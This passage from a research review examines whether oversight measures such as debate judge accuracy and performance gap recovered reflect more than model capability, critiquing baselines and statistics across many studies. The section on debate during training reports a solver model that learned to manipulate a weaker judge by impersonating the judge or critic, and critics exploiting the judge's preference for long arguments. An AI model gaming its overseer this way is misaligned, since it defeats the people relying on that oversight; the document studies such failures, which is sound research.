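The partial correlation is sensitive to its inputs. It would be 0.31 if the correlations with capability were 0.75 rather than 0.80, and −0.08 if they were 0.85. A noisy capabilities score also removes too little of the effect of capability. If the measured score had a correlation of only 0.90 with true capability, the two correlations of 0.80 would appear as 0.72, and the partial correlation would be 0.38, more than twice its correct value. Researchers could mistake the excess for a safety property.

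When a score depends on two models, the calculation has to remove the effect of both models' capability. Researchers can do this by regressing each score on C and A and correlating the residuals. Adding the gap as a third control changes nothing, because C and A already determine it.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* applies the method to single models, using ranks and a capability measure based on MMLU and GPQA. Capability had a correlation of 0.60 with how often agents succeeded at a set of retail tasks. After adjustment for capability, none of three agent-safety scores had a correlation with task success stronger than 0.23 in either direction. But the study was too small to detect most relationships reliably, since it had an 80% chance of finding a correlation only if it was about 0.62 or stronger. AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful tasks, still had a correlation of 0.72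 with a separate test of resistance to jailbreaks after the adjustment. This is expected, because both tests score compliance with harmful requests.

### Published analyses of pairs

No published study appears to have used either method on a protocol's score across pairs of models. The closest analysis of pairs is by Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), who tested whether judge models favor models that make the same mistakes as they do, in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. Nine judges marked 39 models' written answers to difficult questions as right or wrong, without an answer key. The correlation between a model's mark and its similarity to the judge averaged 0.84. More accurate models might resemble capable judges and also deserve higher marks, so the researchers controlled for the accuracy of the model being marked. The partial correlations ranged from 0.35 to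 0.65 across the nine judges, and all were statistically significant.

In one case, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from its much smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the Llama model was more accurate, at 51% against 41% on multiple-choice versions of the questions. Two overseers with the same capabilities score may therefore differ in how well they can supervise a particular model, because one makes more of the same mistakes as that model. Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more alike as capability rises. A regression that left out similarity could attribute some of its effect to capability, so a full analysis of pairs should include similarity. The paper's analysis doesn't test a protocol, though, because the judges only marked finished answers, and it measures the share of answers a judge accepts rather than how often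 the judge is right.

*Do Before You Judge* (2025) uses partial correlation on individual questions to test whether a judge that can answer a question itself is also more likely to assess another model's answer to it correctly. The calculation controls for whether the other model's answer was right, because this could affect how easy it is to judge. A similar adjustment would be useful in oversight experiments, but the method describes how one judge's abilities relate to each other and doesn't measure what a protocol adds.

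Elasky and colleagues come closer to relating a protocol's benefit to the gap between debater and judge. Two of their coding pairs had almost identical gaps between the debater's and the judge's solve rates, at 8.5 and 8.7 percentage points. They scored each protocol by macro-F1, which averages how well the judge handles correct and incorrect answers. In the first pair, debate improved on consultancy by 7 to 14 points, depending on the prompt. In the second, the improvement was 1.4 points and not statistically significant. The size of the general gap therefore explains little of the difference in debate's benefit between these two pairs.

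The gap between the critic and the judge in one ability, telling right answers from wrong ones, fitted the results better. Debate helped in the three pairs where the critic, the model that challenges the proposed answer, was clearly better at this than the judge, and failed in the two pairs where it was not. This suggests that G should measure the ability the protocol relies on. But Elasky and colleagues say they cannot separate this gap from broader differences in capability using their five pairs, partly because one of their two tasks was much harder than the other.

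Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues estimated something like an overseen slope for several protocols, using one judge and five versions of the overseen model. They measured each version's strength by how much it persuaded that same judge, so the two quantities they compared came from the same judgments. A capabilities score from outside benchmarks would avoid this overlap.

### Pairs that share a model

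Testing more pairs adds less information than the number of pairs suggests. Five overseers and eight overseen models make 40 pairs but include only 13 models. If one overseen model is unusually persuasive for its capability, the scores for all five of its pairs shift together. An overseer's unaided score, which is the baseline, is the same in all eight of its pairs, so the estimate of b from the baseline rests on five measurements rather than 40.

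Treating scores that share a model as independent can make a weak result look firm. A correlation of 0.60 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.36 to 0.77 with 40 independent points, but −0.18 to 0.92 with eight. The uncertainty in the relationship between the score and the overseen model's capability may be closer to the wider interval, because only eight overseen models differ in capability.

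Researchers can allow for this by resampling whole models instead of pairs, or by fitting a regression with a separate random effect for each overseer and each overseen model. They should also check whether the result holds when any one model is removed. They may need to treat models from the same developer as a group. *Safety, or Just Capability?* reports a correlation of 0.02 that ranged from −0.22 to 0.39 when each developer's models were removed in turn.

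The choice of pairs matters as much as their number. If every overseer is one step behind the model it oversees, the gap between them hardly varies and the data cannot give a useful estimate of e. Engels and colleagues avoided this by testing each overseer against many opponents, both weaker and stronger. But their ratings come from games played under a protocol, and they have no baseline in which the overseer works alone. Estimating all the coefficients would require a similar grid of pairs, unaided scores for every model, and a deception condition.

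## Does judge accuracy in debate experiments show more than capability?

Few debate experiments cover close to a full grid of overseers and overseen models. Most hold both models fixed and change the protocol. Some also hold the judge fixed and change the debaters, which is enough to estimate an overseen slope. How much any of these results shows about oversight depends largely on what the researchers compare debate with.

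### How a debate experiment works

Kenton and colleagues ran one of the largest debate experiments, on nine sets of questions, and several later ones follow a similar procedure. They took 128 questions from each set and reduced every question to two options, the correct answer and a wrong one chosen at random. Two copies of Gemini Pro 1.5 each defended one option for three rounds. In each round, both read the arguments from earlier rounds and then wrote at the same time. The debaters could reason in private before writing, but the judge read only their arguments. The judge then picked an option, which the researchers checked against the answer key.

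The usual baselines are the judge alone, open consultancy, and assigned consultancy, in which the researchers choose the answer the consultant defends. Kenton and colleagues ran assigned consultancy twice for every question, once for each answer. If the debaters have a text the judge can't see, researchers can add a fourth baseline in which the judge reads the text and answers without a debate.

### Information gaps and capability gaps

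Much of the early work relied on an information gap, in which the debaters can read a text that the judge cannot. Showing the judge the text would close this gap. Scalable oversight has to bridge a capability gap, in which everyone sees the same material but the debaters understand it better. If the judge can't follow a difficult proof, for example, showing it to them doesn't close the gap.

The first experiments used QuALITY, the set of questions about long texts, and limited judges' access to those texts. Parrish and colleagues (2022) tested one-round and later two-round debates between people, and neither significantly improved judges' accuracy. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023) also used human judges. According to Kenton and colleagues, debate worked in that study with skilled human debaters but not with GPT-4 debaters. This is a crude positive overseen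 slope, since the better debaters helped judges more.

Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used language models as debaters and both models and people as judges. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy or on their own, and their accuracy rose as the debaters became more persuasive. Debate and consultancy used the same models, so a better model cannot explain the difference between them. The comparison with the judge alone is harder to interpret, because the debaters could quote from a text the judge could not see, and a tool confirmed that the quotations were genuine. Such quotations should help a judge under almost any rules.

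Elasky and colleagues note that debate's advantage weakens when the judge can read the passage, which suggests that some of that advantage came from finding evidence rather than from better checking. Khan and colleagues also tried some questions without a hidden text, and debate did no better than direct answers on those. But they reported this result only for judges that were the same model as the debaters, so there was no capability gap between judge and debaters.

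Kenton and colleagues included both kinds of gap. Three of their nine question sets came with an article that only the debaters could read, and the other six did not. GPQA appeared in both forms. The debaters were always Gemini Pro 1.5 while the judge varied, so the results provide both an overseer slope and a comparison of protocols.

When the judges could not see the article, three of the four were more accurate with debate than alone. Gemma 7B, the weakest, did about equally well either way. All four were most accurate when they could read the article. Debate therefore conveyed some of the missing information, but less than the article did.

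Without a hidden article, most of this advantage disappeared. On the five text-only sets, Gemma 7B did worse under debate than alone. GPT-3.5 did better, with a p-value of 0.037, which is weak evidence when testing four judges. Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no significant difference, and Gemini Pro 1.5, judging copies of itself, did worse. On the remaining set, which combined text with images, debate and the judge alone did not differ significantly. Debate beat assigned consultancy on all three types of task.

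More capable models were generally better judges, so the overseer slope was positive. But when Kenton and colleagues prompted judges to reason step by step before choosing, accuracy tended to fall or stay the same, which raises doubts about what the judges contributed. The researchers suspect that weaker judges then relied on their own reasoning and ignored better reasoning from the debaters.

### What happens when the debaters improve

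To estimate the overseen slope, Kenton and colleagues held the judge fixed and gave each debater an Elo rating, the measure of skill used in chess. A debater wins when the judge picks its answer, so the rating measures how persuasive it is. The five debaters were four models and a version of Gemini Pro 1.5 that chose the most persuasive of four drafts. On questions with a hidden article, the judge was more accurate when the debaters had higher ratings. On the other text questions, both the ratings and the judge's accuracy varied much less. Kenton and colleagues call the overall effect relatively small, and weaker than the one Khan and colleagues found.

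This slope differs from a slope over capability because the ratings come from the verdicts of the judge whose accuracy they are supposed to predict. GPT-3.5's rating was also lower than its general ability would suggest, perhaps because a Gemini judge prefers arguments written by Gemini models. Choosing the best of four drafts raised Gemini Pro 1.5's rating without significantly raising the judge's accuracy, so even with the same model, persuasiveness can rise without a matching rise in accuracy.

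*Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) reports a more encouraging result from a similar test. The researchers evolved the debaters' prompts over 15 generations, favoring those that won debates, and judge accuracy on held-out questions rose with the debaters' ratings. They changed the prompts and not the model, so the improvement can't be explained by a more capable model. They call the result only relatively weak evidence that debate between ideal players would bring out the truth.

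Judge accuracy can also fall as the overseen model gets stronger. This happened in a 2024 experiment that Recchia and colleagues review, because judges agreed with stronger consultants more often whether or not the consultants were right. This is a good reason to reject the simplest form of the capability objection. If judge accuracy only reflected how capable the overseen model was, it would rise with a stronger model under any protocol.

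### When blind trust is the baseline

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues make two arguments against using judge accuracy to evaluate protocols. The first is that OpenTrust, or blind trust, can score highly without providing any oversight. In a small test on school mathematics problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the correct answer more than 90% of the time, so a judge who always believed it would have scored just as high.

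Kenton and colleagues' results allow the same comparison, and debate never clearly beat asking Gemini Pro 1.5 and accepting its answer. A judge who always did so would have been right on 88% of the questions with a hidden article, 84% of the other text questions and 71% of those with images. On the first two types of task, even Gemini Pro 1.5 was less accurate as a judge of debates than when it answered directly with the same material, and the weaker judges generally did worse still. On the questions with images, Gemini Pro 1.5 was about as accurate in both roles.

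A little algebra shows how demanding this baseline is. Suppose the model is right on a share q of two-choice questions, and the judge rejects a share w of its wrong answers and a share r of its right ones. The judge's accuracy is

q(1 − r) + (1 − q)w

This is higher than q, the score from blind trust, only if

w / r > q / (1 − q)

If a model is right 84% of the time, a judge must be more than five times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one to do better than accepting every answer. At 97% accuracy, the judge must be more than 32 times as likely. Participants in Recchia and colleagues' study needed a ratio of three but reached about two.

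Researchers who compare protocols only by accuracy can overlook one that helps judges catch more mistakes. The open versions of consultancy and debate tested by Kenton and colleagues are an example. In open consultancy, judges believed the consultant about equally often whether it was right or wrong. In open debate, where one debater defends the answer the model prefers and the other must oppose it, judges rejected many more of the wrong answers but also somewhat more of the right ones. Because right answers were far more common, accuracy was still higher under open consultancy on questions with a hidden article. On the other questions, the strongest judge was about equally accurate under both protocols, and weaker judges were more accurate under open consultancy.

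Assigned debate avoids part of this difficulty because two copies of the same model defend opposite answers, so the judge can't simply trust the model. Accuracy above 50% must come from the judge's own knowledge or from differences between the arguments. This makes assigned debate a better test of judging than open consultancy, but it doesn't show that debate would help someone who could rely on the model's honest answer.

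### The weak-baseline problem

The second argument is that comparisons with the judge alone are confounded, because any protocol that involves a stronger model gives the judge some of that model's information or intelligence. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues see no obvious way to adjust for this. The problem is clearest when the stronger model can read a text hidden from the judge, but it can also arise in mathematics, where a good worked solution can make the judge more accurate even if the protocol's rules achieve nothing.

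Researchers often compare debate with assigned consultancy instead, because its judge also hears from a strong model. For example, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that debate beat consultancy with all five types of judge it tested. Judge accuracy reached 78.5% when the judges were language models playing human personas and the debaters knew which persona they had to convince. But Sudhir and colleagues point out that assigned consultancy is also a weak baseline, because beating it shows only that hearing both sides is better than hearing just the wrong side half the time. Kenton and colleagues concede much the same about their own comparison. Sudhir and colleagues propose scoring a protocol by how much more it rewards a model for arguing for the truth than for a falsehood.

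A fairer baseline would give the judge the same help without the debate. Jiang and colleagues included one, called double consultancy, in which the judge reads two strong models' defenses of their own answers, each written without seeing the other's arguments. With the same models and starting answers, judges averaged 57.0% accuracy under double consultancy and 49.2% under debate.

Double consultancy also came within about five points of Jiang and colleagues' own protocol for resolving disagreements, and that protocol's lead came entirely from one of the two pairs of models. With the other pair, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, double consultancy did better by almost three points. Discussion between these two models worked especially badly on the hardest questions, which were taken from Humanity's Last Exam. Judges scored about 38% after the models discussed their answers, compared with 57% when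 they read the models' separate arguments, because the models had often agreed on the wrong answer.

### Recent debates without a hidden text

Carro and colleagues tested debate with a capability gap and no hidden text. Claude Opus 4.5 debated itself about obscure scientific and technological developments, and the judges were people recruited online or other language models. The experimenters recruited roughly equal numbers of people with correct and incorrect general beliefs about each topic. The human judges' accuracy rose significantly, from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% afterwards. In the consultancy group, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

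The debater was the same in both groups, so this compares protocols. The result is less decisive than the before-and-after figures suggest. The published percentages fit a debate group of 92 people, which would put the 95% interval around 57.6% at about 47% to 68%. The debate group finished nine points above the consultancy group, a gap that could easily happen by chance.

Language models judged the same debates, with these results for six that answered without any planted beliefs.

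| Judge | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | −24.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | +5.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | −6.3 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | −1.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | −0.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | +3.0 |

Only the changes for Gemma-3-4B and GPT-5.2 were statistically significant. Accuracy varied more between judges after the debate than before it, so debate seems to have made the overseer slope steeper, whereas a protocol for weak overseers should make it flatter. Carro and colleagues consider the capability gap largest for people and for small open models such as Gemma-3-4B. People became more accurate after debate, but all three small models in the study became less accurate, so the size of the gap alone doesn't determine whether debate helps.

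The table also shows that people would have been more accurate if they had trusted a model's answers. Gemma-3-4B, a small model, answered 72.3% of the questions correctly without reading a debate, while people who read one answered 57.6% correctly. Opus 4.5's own answers would presumably have been better still. But blind trust could not have corrected a model's mistakes, and people who read a debate did at least move towards the truth when equally able debaters argued each side.

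The clearest gain over trusting the first answer comes from Elasky and colleagues, whose debaters could take whichever side they believed. One copy of the strong model proposed a solution, another said whether it was right, and the weaker judge decided. They scored judges by macro-F1 because a judge can get high accuracy by always giving the same verdict. Qwen3.5-122B solved about 74% of their programming problems, so a judge that accepted every answer would have about 74% accuracy but a macro-F1 of only about 0.42, since it would never identify a wrong answer. Under debate, the judge's macro-F1 was 0.83. Accuracy can't be lower than macro-F1 when there are two classes, so the judge's accuracy was also at least nine points higher than it would have been from accepting every answer.

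But the judge could also have trusted the critic. In the three model pairings where debate helped, judges who saw the critic's verdict scored within three points of the critic's own macro-F1, so copying the critic would have worked about as well. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first message, and later rebuttals made no measurable difference.

Elasky and colleagues also changed the judge while keeping every transcript the same. With Qwen3.5-35B as the judge, macro-F1 was 0.692 under open consultancy and 0.833 under debate. With Qwen3.5-122B, a model as large as the debaters, macro-F1 was 0.805 under consultancy and 0.837 under debate. The overseer slope was therefore steep for consultancy and almost flat for debate, and the better judge reduced debate's advantage over consultancy by about three quarters.

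Copying the critic would also produce a flat slope, but the transcripts suggest these judges did more than copy. In nearly all the correct verdicts the researchers reviewed, the judge had checked the solution for itself. But the researchers didn't tell the critics to mislead anyone, so the experiment couldn't show whether this checking would have caught a dishonest critic.

Even the consultancy baseline depended on the wording of the judge's prompt. The original prompt included instructions to treat the model's defense of its own answer as biased and to work through an example. A simpler prompt without these warnings raised the smaller judge's macro-F1 under consultancy from 0.692 to 0.774 but barely changed it under debate. This halved the apparent benefit of debate with the same models.

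### Debate during training

All the experiments so far give a judge some arguments and record its verdict. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* tests what a model learns when the judge's verdicts are its reward. A model in the Gemini 2.5 Flash class solved mathematics problems, and a weaker, fixed judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, decided whether each answer was correct. In the baseline, the judge saw only the solution. In debate, a second copy of the model first criticised the solution, and it received more reward the less the judge believed the solution. Both versions started from the same model and used the same judge.

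In the baseline, the solver learned to manipulate the judge. About 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or the critic. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. The researchers scored the judge by the correlation between its verdicts and the truth, which gives no credit for accepting every answer. This correlation fell steadily in the baseline but stayed stable for much longer under debate. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without it, compared with 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers.

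Blind trust can't produce this result, because a judge that accepted every answer would reward right and wrong ones equally, and training would not push the solver toward accuracy. The judge also stays fixed while the model it oversees improves, so the design measures something close to an overseen slope within a single training run.

However, the debate solver trained more slowly, which complicates the comparison. For stability, the researchers used a quarter of the learning rate for debate, and only half of each debate batch trained the solver. So the solver had less opportunity to learn how to exploit the judge in the same number of steps. This could explain part of the delay in reward hacking, and perhaps some of the two-point difference in peak accuracy.

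A further test is less open to this objection because it compares two forms of debate. The researchers weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than fifty words. With this weaker judge, adding a rebuttal from the solver made the judge's verdicts more reliable and the solver more accurate. The rebuttal had not helped with the standard judge. The extra round thus helped when the judge was less able to work out the answer itself, even though the solver and critic filled their messages with capital letters, accusations and invented errors.

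These results also required limits on what the critic could write. In early runs without a word limit, critics won almost every time by writing at length, because the judge favored longer arguments. The researchers limited critiques to 150 words, and they expect that debate training without a restriction of this kind would usually teach models to exploit the judge. The limit can also prevent an honest critic from explaining a subtle mistake.

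## Does performance gap recovered remove the effect of capability?

Weak-to-strong training replaces the judge with a set of labels, and its usual score includes a correction that judge accuracy lacks. Burns and colleagues define performance gap recovered as

PGR = (weak-to-strong − weak) / (strong ceiling − weak)

Here "weak" is the supervisor's score, "weak-to-strong" is the student's score after training on the weak labels, and the ceiling is what the student would score if trained on correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 70% and the ceiling is 80%, the student recovered 10 of the 20 points, so PGR is 0.5. A student that only matches its supervisor gets 0, and one that reaches its ceiling gets 1.

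### What dividing by the gap does

The division looks like a control for capability because a stronger model usually has a higher ceiling. If a larger student does better only because it knows more, the ceiling should go up as well, and the ratio may not change. Rearranging the formula shows when this works:

weak-to-strong = PGR × strong ceiling + (1 − PGR) × weak

The student's score is a weighted average of its ceiling and its supervisor's score, and PGR is the weight on the ceiling. PGR removes the effect of capability if this weight stays the same when the models change. The definition doesn't guarantee this, so only experiments can show whether it does.

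Researchers often compare two training methods using the same supervisor, strong model and ceiling. In those comparisons, PGR ranks the methods exactly as accuracy does. Dividing by the performance gap matters when researchers compare different models or tasks.

A method can also raise the ceiling. Burns and colleagues first trained some student models to predict conversations, then trained them to judge which of two replies people prefer. The extra training helps even a model that later trains on correct labels, so they gave it to the ceiling model too. PGR still rose by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points. With the old ceiling, the increase would have included the strong model's general improvement at the task.

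### The scaling trends of 2023

Burns and colleagues used pretrained models from the GPT-4 family that spanned seven orders of magnitude of training compute. They turned 22 language datasets, on subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment, into yes-or-no questions on which guessing scores 50%. Each supervisor learned from correct labels on half of a dataset and then labeled the other half for the student. The second task was to find the best first move in chess puzzles. The third was reward modeling, in which a model predicts which of two ChatGPT replies a human rater preferred. Reward models supply the training signal in RLHF, so this task is the closest of the three to the problem that motivates the research.

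| Task | PGR with ordinary training | Effect of a larger student, same supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language datasets (median) | Above 20% even with very weak supervisors, often above 50% for the largest students | PGR rises |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, sometimes above 40% when the models are close in size | PGR falls |
| Reward modeling | Usually about 10%, almost never above 20% | Little change |

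The capabilities correlation for PGR would therefore be positive on the language datasets and negative in chess. Pooling the two could produce a correlation near zero, which would make PGR look unrelated to capability even though it varied with capability on both.

The trend can also depend on the training method. In bootstrapping, the supervisor trains a slightly larger model, which then labels examples for a larger one, and so on up to the final student. When Burns and colleagues tried this in chess with two intermediate models, PGR improved most for the largest students, where ordinary training had done badly. Bootstrapping helped only slightly on the language tasks in early tests, and not at all in reward modeling.

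### Accuracy and PGR can move in opposite directions

The invented figures below show how this can happen. One supervisor, which scores 60%, labels data for four students of increasing capability. The zero-shot baseline is each student's score when it is only prompted, without any labels from the supervisor.

| Student | Strong ceiling | Score after weak labels | PGR | Zero-shot baseline | Change from zero-shot |
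|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 65 | 0.50 | 62 | +3 |
| B | 80 | 69 | 0.45 | 70 | −1 |
| C | 90 | 73 | 0.43 | 80 | −7 |
| D | 95 | 74 | 0.40 | 88 | −14 |

From A to D, accuracy rises at each step and PGR falls, so their rank correlations with capability are 1 and −1. Dividing by the gap has reversed the relationship with capability, not removed it. From the same runs, a laboratory could report accuracy and claim that weak supervision works better on stronger models, or report PGR and claim the opposite.

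An image-recognition experiment by Burns and colleagues has the same pattern. The supervisor was AlexNet, an early image classifier with an accuracy of 56.6%. One student reached 60.7% against a ceiling of 63.7%, and a stronger one reached 64.2% against a ceiling of 74.9%. The stronger student was 3.5 points more accurate, but its PGR was 41.5%, compared with 57.8% for the weaker one.

The unit of performance can even determine whether PGR rises or falls as students get larger. Suppose the supervisor again scores 60%, one student gets 70% with a ceiling of 80%, and a larger one gets 78% with a ceiling of 95%. PGR rises slightly, from 0.50 to 0.51, but it falls from 0.45 to 0.34 if the same scores are expressed as log-odds. Log-odds treat a step from 90% to 95% as larger than one from 60% to 65%, and neither they nor percentages are obviously the right unit.

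A better supervisor can also lower PGR. Suppose a supervisor improves from 60% to 70% and its student from 70% to 74%, while the ceiling stays at 80%. The student has gained four points, but PGR drops from 0.5 to 0.4 because the supervisor has gained ten. The drop is reasonable if PGR is meant to measure how far a student goes beyond its supervisor, but it doesn't mean that supervision got worse.

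### What the student could do without the labels

The last column of the invented table shows a different defect. The labels improved student A's score by three points but made student D 14 points worse than it was when simply prompted. D's PGR is still 40%, because the formula compares the student with its supervisor, not with the same model before training.

This problem has occurred in practice. Models in the GPT-4 family had seen many chess games in pretraining, so they could suggest moves without further training, and larger models were better at it. Burns and colleagues found that strong students trained on labels from much weaker supervisors sometimes scored lower than the same models did zero-shot.

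Burns and colleagues also compared fine-tuning on correct labels with prompting on seven of the language tasks. Prompting worked badly for most model sizes, but for the largest models, a prompt with five correctly labeled examples rivaled fine-tuning on many of the tasks. Five examples are too few to teach a model much about ethics or science, so the models must have known most of the answers already. Burns and colleagues conclude that this knowledge is relatively straightforward to elicit from very large models. A high PGR for a large student may therefore mean that its knowledge was easy to elicit and that many kinds of label would have elicited it.

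The models still did worse when the five examples carried the weak supervisor's labels instead of correct ones, and they did better when the supervisor was stronger. For the largest students, prompting with weak labels matched or beat ordinary weak-to-strong fine-tuning.

*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026) reports a clear case of weak supervision doing harm. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had already learned to follow instructions, on answers written by the 3B version of the same model. Its average win rate on two tests of instruction following fell from 35.2% to 23.4%, and its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 80.4% to 75.3%. The 3B model's average win rate was about 23%, so the larger model lost nearly all its advantage on those two tests. Its PGR on them would still be slightly positive with any ceiling above the 3B model's score, because it finished marginally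 ahead of its supervisor.

Weak supervision can still be useful. The same paper proposes a way of generating the smaller model's answers that raised the average to 52.7%. The method compares answers from the small model before and after preference training, and favors words that became more likely. The gain of 17.5 points over the untouched model is more informative than a PGR would be, because it measures what the new training added.

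A zero-shot baseline is sometimes unavailable or misleading. A pretrained image model can't output labels until someone trains a classifier on top of it, and there may be no natural prompt for predicting a rater's preferences. A prompted model may also give a worse answer than it could, which is one of the problems weak labels are meant to solve. Where a baseline exists, papers should still report it next to PGR and explain its limits. Some newer elicitation measures account for the baseline by subtracting zero-shot accuracy.

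### Where a higher PGR comes from

The best-known improvement in PGR came from what Burns and colleagues call an auxiliary confidence loss. Ordinary training penalizes the student for departing from the weak labels. The new method adds a second penalty, for departing from the student's own best guess:

L = (1 − α) · CE(student, weak label) + α · CE(student, student's own guess)

CE is cross-entropy, a standard measure of how far predicted probabilities are from a target. The student's guess is its own prediction rounded to yes or no. The weight α is the share of the training target that comes from this guess. It starts at zero and increases over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.

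With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. Smaller students did slightly worse with it than with ordinary training. One would expect this difference if much of the improvement comes from the student's prior knowledge, since smaller students have less of it.

Burns and colleagues intended the method to work this way. They want the student to learn what the supervisor's labels are meant to convey and ignore the mistakes in them, and they found that the confidence loss mainly reduced copying of wrong labels. On this view, the labels identify the task and the student supplies the answers, so the labels could be useful supervision even if they carry little information about individual questions. But PGR can't show how much the labels contributed, even when the score is near-perfect, like the 0.97 in one 2026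 experiment. A student trained only on its own rounded guesses would be an informative comparison.

The rounding rule also uses some outside information. Burns and colleagues set the threshold so that exactly half the examples in each batch counted as yes, which matches their balanced datasets. This threshold had little effect for most pairs of models but improved results significantly in a few settings.

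### Two reasons the results may be too optimistic

Burns and colleagues think two main differences between their experiments and the supervision of superhuman models could make their results look better than they should. They call the first imitation saliency. Future models will probably have had far more training in imitating people than these strong models had in imitating small models, so they may copy a supervisor's mistakes more readily. In these experiments, however, larger students copied their supervisors' errors less often than smaller ones, despite training on the same labels.

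Part of the rise in PGR on language tasks may therefore come from the difficulty of copying a small model. To test this, the researchers made copying trivial by adding to every question a sentence that gave the weak supervisor's answer and asked what the student thought. Average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 with ordinary training, and from about 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss. The models, tasks and label accuracy were unchanged, so making the supervisor easier to imitate was enough to remove almost all of the PGR.

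They also compared kinds of error in a simpler experiment, where they trained small classifiers on a language model's internal representation of science questions. When the student could reproduce the supervisor's errors exactly, it barely improved on the supervisor. When they instead flipped correct labels at random until the labels were as inaccurate as the supervisor's, the student did much better than its labels. It couldn't predict the random errors, so with enough examples they averaged out. Human errors are likely to be more systematic than random flips.

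The second difference is pretraining leakage. The GPT-4 family was probably trained on science questions much like those in the tests, with answers written by people, so the models had already been exposed to human-level performance on these tasks. Knowledge that no human has written down may be harder to elicit. Burns and colleagues suspect that leakage helps prompting more than fine-tuning. If so, today's zero-shot baselines may also be higher than future ones.

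Their image experiment avoids this kind of leakage. The student models had learned from pictures alone, with no category labels, and still recovered between 42% and 58% of the gap. So leakage is unlikely to explain all weak-to-strong generalization, although the experiment involved only two students and one supervisor.

### Why disagreement limits the gain

A student can beat its supervisor only on questions where the two disagree. Suppose that they disagree on a share D of yes-or-no questions and that the student is right on a share a of those. Its accuracy then exceeds the supervisor's by

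D × (2a − 1)

To score 14 points higher than its supervisor, a student must disagree with the supervisor on at least 14% of the questions, or on 28% if the student is right in three quarters of the disagreements. Ordinary weak-to-strong training, however, rewards the student for agreeing with the supervisor.

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove a similar limit for models that output probabilities. They measure both error and disagreement by KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. For some positive constant c,

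student's error ≥ supervisor's error − c × √(disagreement)

Training on weak labels reduces the student's disagreement with its supervisor, which lowers the largest improvement the student could make. The formula doesn't imply that more disagreement is always better, and a matching upper bound allows the student to become worse by the same amount. For certain regression problems, and under additional assumptions about the models, Yao and colleagues also prove that the student beats its supervisor by at least the amount of their disagreement.

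The kind of disagreement matters as well. In *Discrepancies are Virtue*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2025) treat fine-tuning as linear regression on features that each model learned in pretraining. In their example, a weak supervisor might recognise a car's make by its body shape and a strong student by its logo. The supervisor's errors then have little to do with the logo, so they act like random noise for the student, which can average them out with enough labels. If both models rely on the shape, the student inherits the errors, however many labels it gets.

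In the simplest version of the theory, noise in the supervisor's own training labels causes nearly all the error. Dong and colleagues then derive the bound

PGR ≥ 1 − [k + (w − k) · s/N] / w

Here w and s are the numbers of feature dimensions that the weak and strong models use, k measures how far these overlap, and N is the number of weak labels. PGR in this formula is based on reductions in prediction error instead of accuracy. As N grows, the bound approaches 1 − k/w. In the simulations, w was 200, s was 100, and k ranged from 10 to 90. The limit is 0.95 when k is 10 and 0.55 when k is 90, even though w and s stay the same.

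By this account, two pairs of models with the same capability gap can have very different PGRs because one pair shares more features. Dong and colleagues note that Goel and colleagues also found weaker gains when student and supervisor were more alike. If models keep making more similar mistakes as they become more capable, PGR could fall as both models improve, even if the training method works just as well.

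Dong and colleagues add another baseline, the strong model trained on the small set of true labels that the weak supervisor learned from. If this baseline beats the weak-to-strong student, researchers would do better to train the strong model directly on those labels. In simulations with high overlap, the student outperformed its supervisor but not this baseline, so its PGR was positive even though the weak supervisor was unnecessary.

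### Small gaps make the ratio unstable

PGR is a fraction, so errors matter more when its denominator is small. A one-point error in the student's score moves PGR by 0.25 if the supervisor and ceiling scores are four points apart, but by 0.025 if they are 40 points apart. Errors in the supervisor and ceiling scores make the estimate even less certain. If those two scores are equal, PGR is undefined.

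The sign of PGR can also mislead when the ceiling is below the supervisor, which might happen if fine-tuning on correct labels goes badly. With a supervisor at 80%, a ceiling of 78% and a student at 79%, PGR is 0.5, although the student is worse than its supervisor. A student at 81% would have a PGR of −0.5.

*How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) provides a real example of a small denominator. A weak model answered each mathematics question ten times, and the student trained on the questions where those answers were most consistent. The student then answered the discarded questions itself, and its most consistent answers joined the training set for a final round. With Llama 3 models on GSM8K, this raised accuracy from 75.2% to 81.5% and PGR from 7% to 120.5%.

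Those figures imply a gap of only about 5.6 points between supervisor and ceiling. On the same test, a DeepSeek student's accuracy rose more, from 62.4% to 72.9%, but its PGR rose only from 51% to 90% because its gap was about 27 points. The Llama student's PGR rose nearly three times as much despite a smaller gain in accuracy.

The PGR of 120.5% also reflects a small difference. The student scored about 1.1 points above the ceiling, which is 15 of the 1,319 test questions and about one standard error. Shi and colleagues report the best result from several filtering thresholds, which makes a lucky high score more likely. Chance may not fully explain the result, since PGR also exceeded 100% on a harder set of mathematics problems. The "ceiling" is the score from one way of training on correct answers, and a method that selects better training examples can surpass it.

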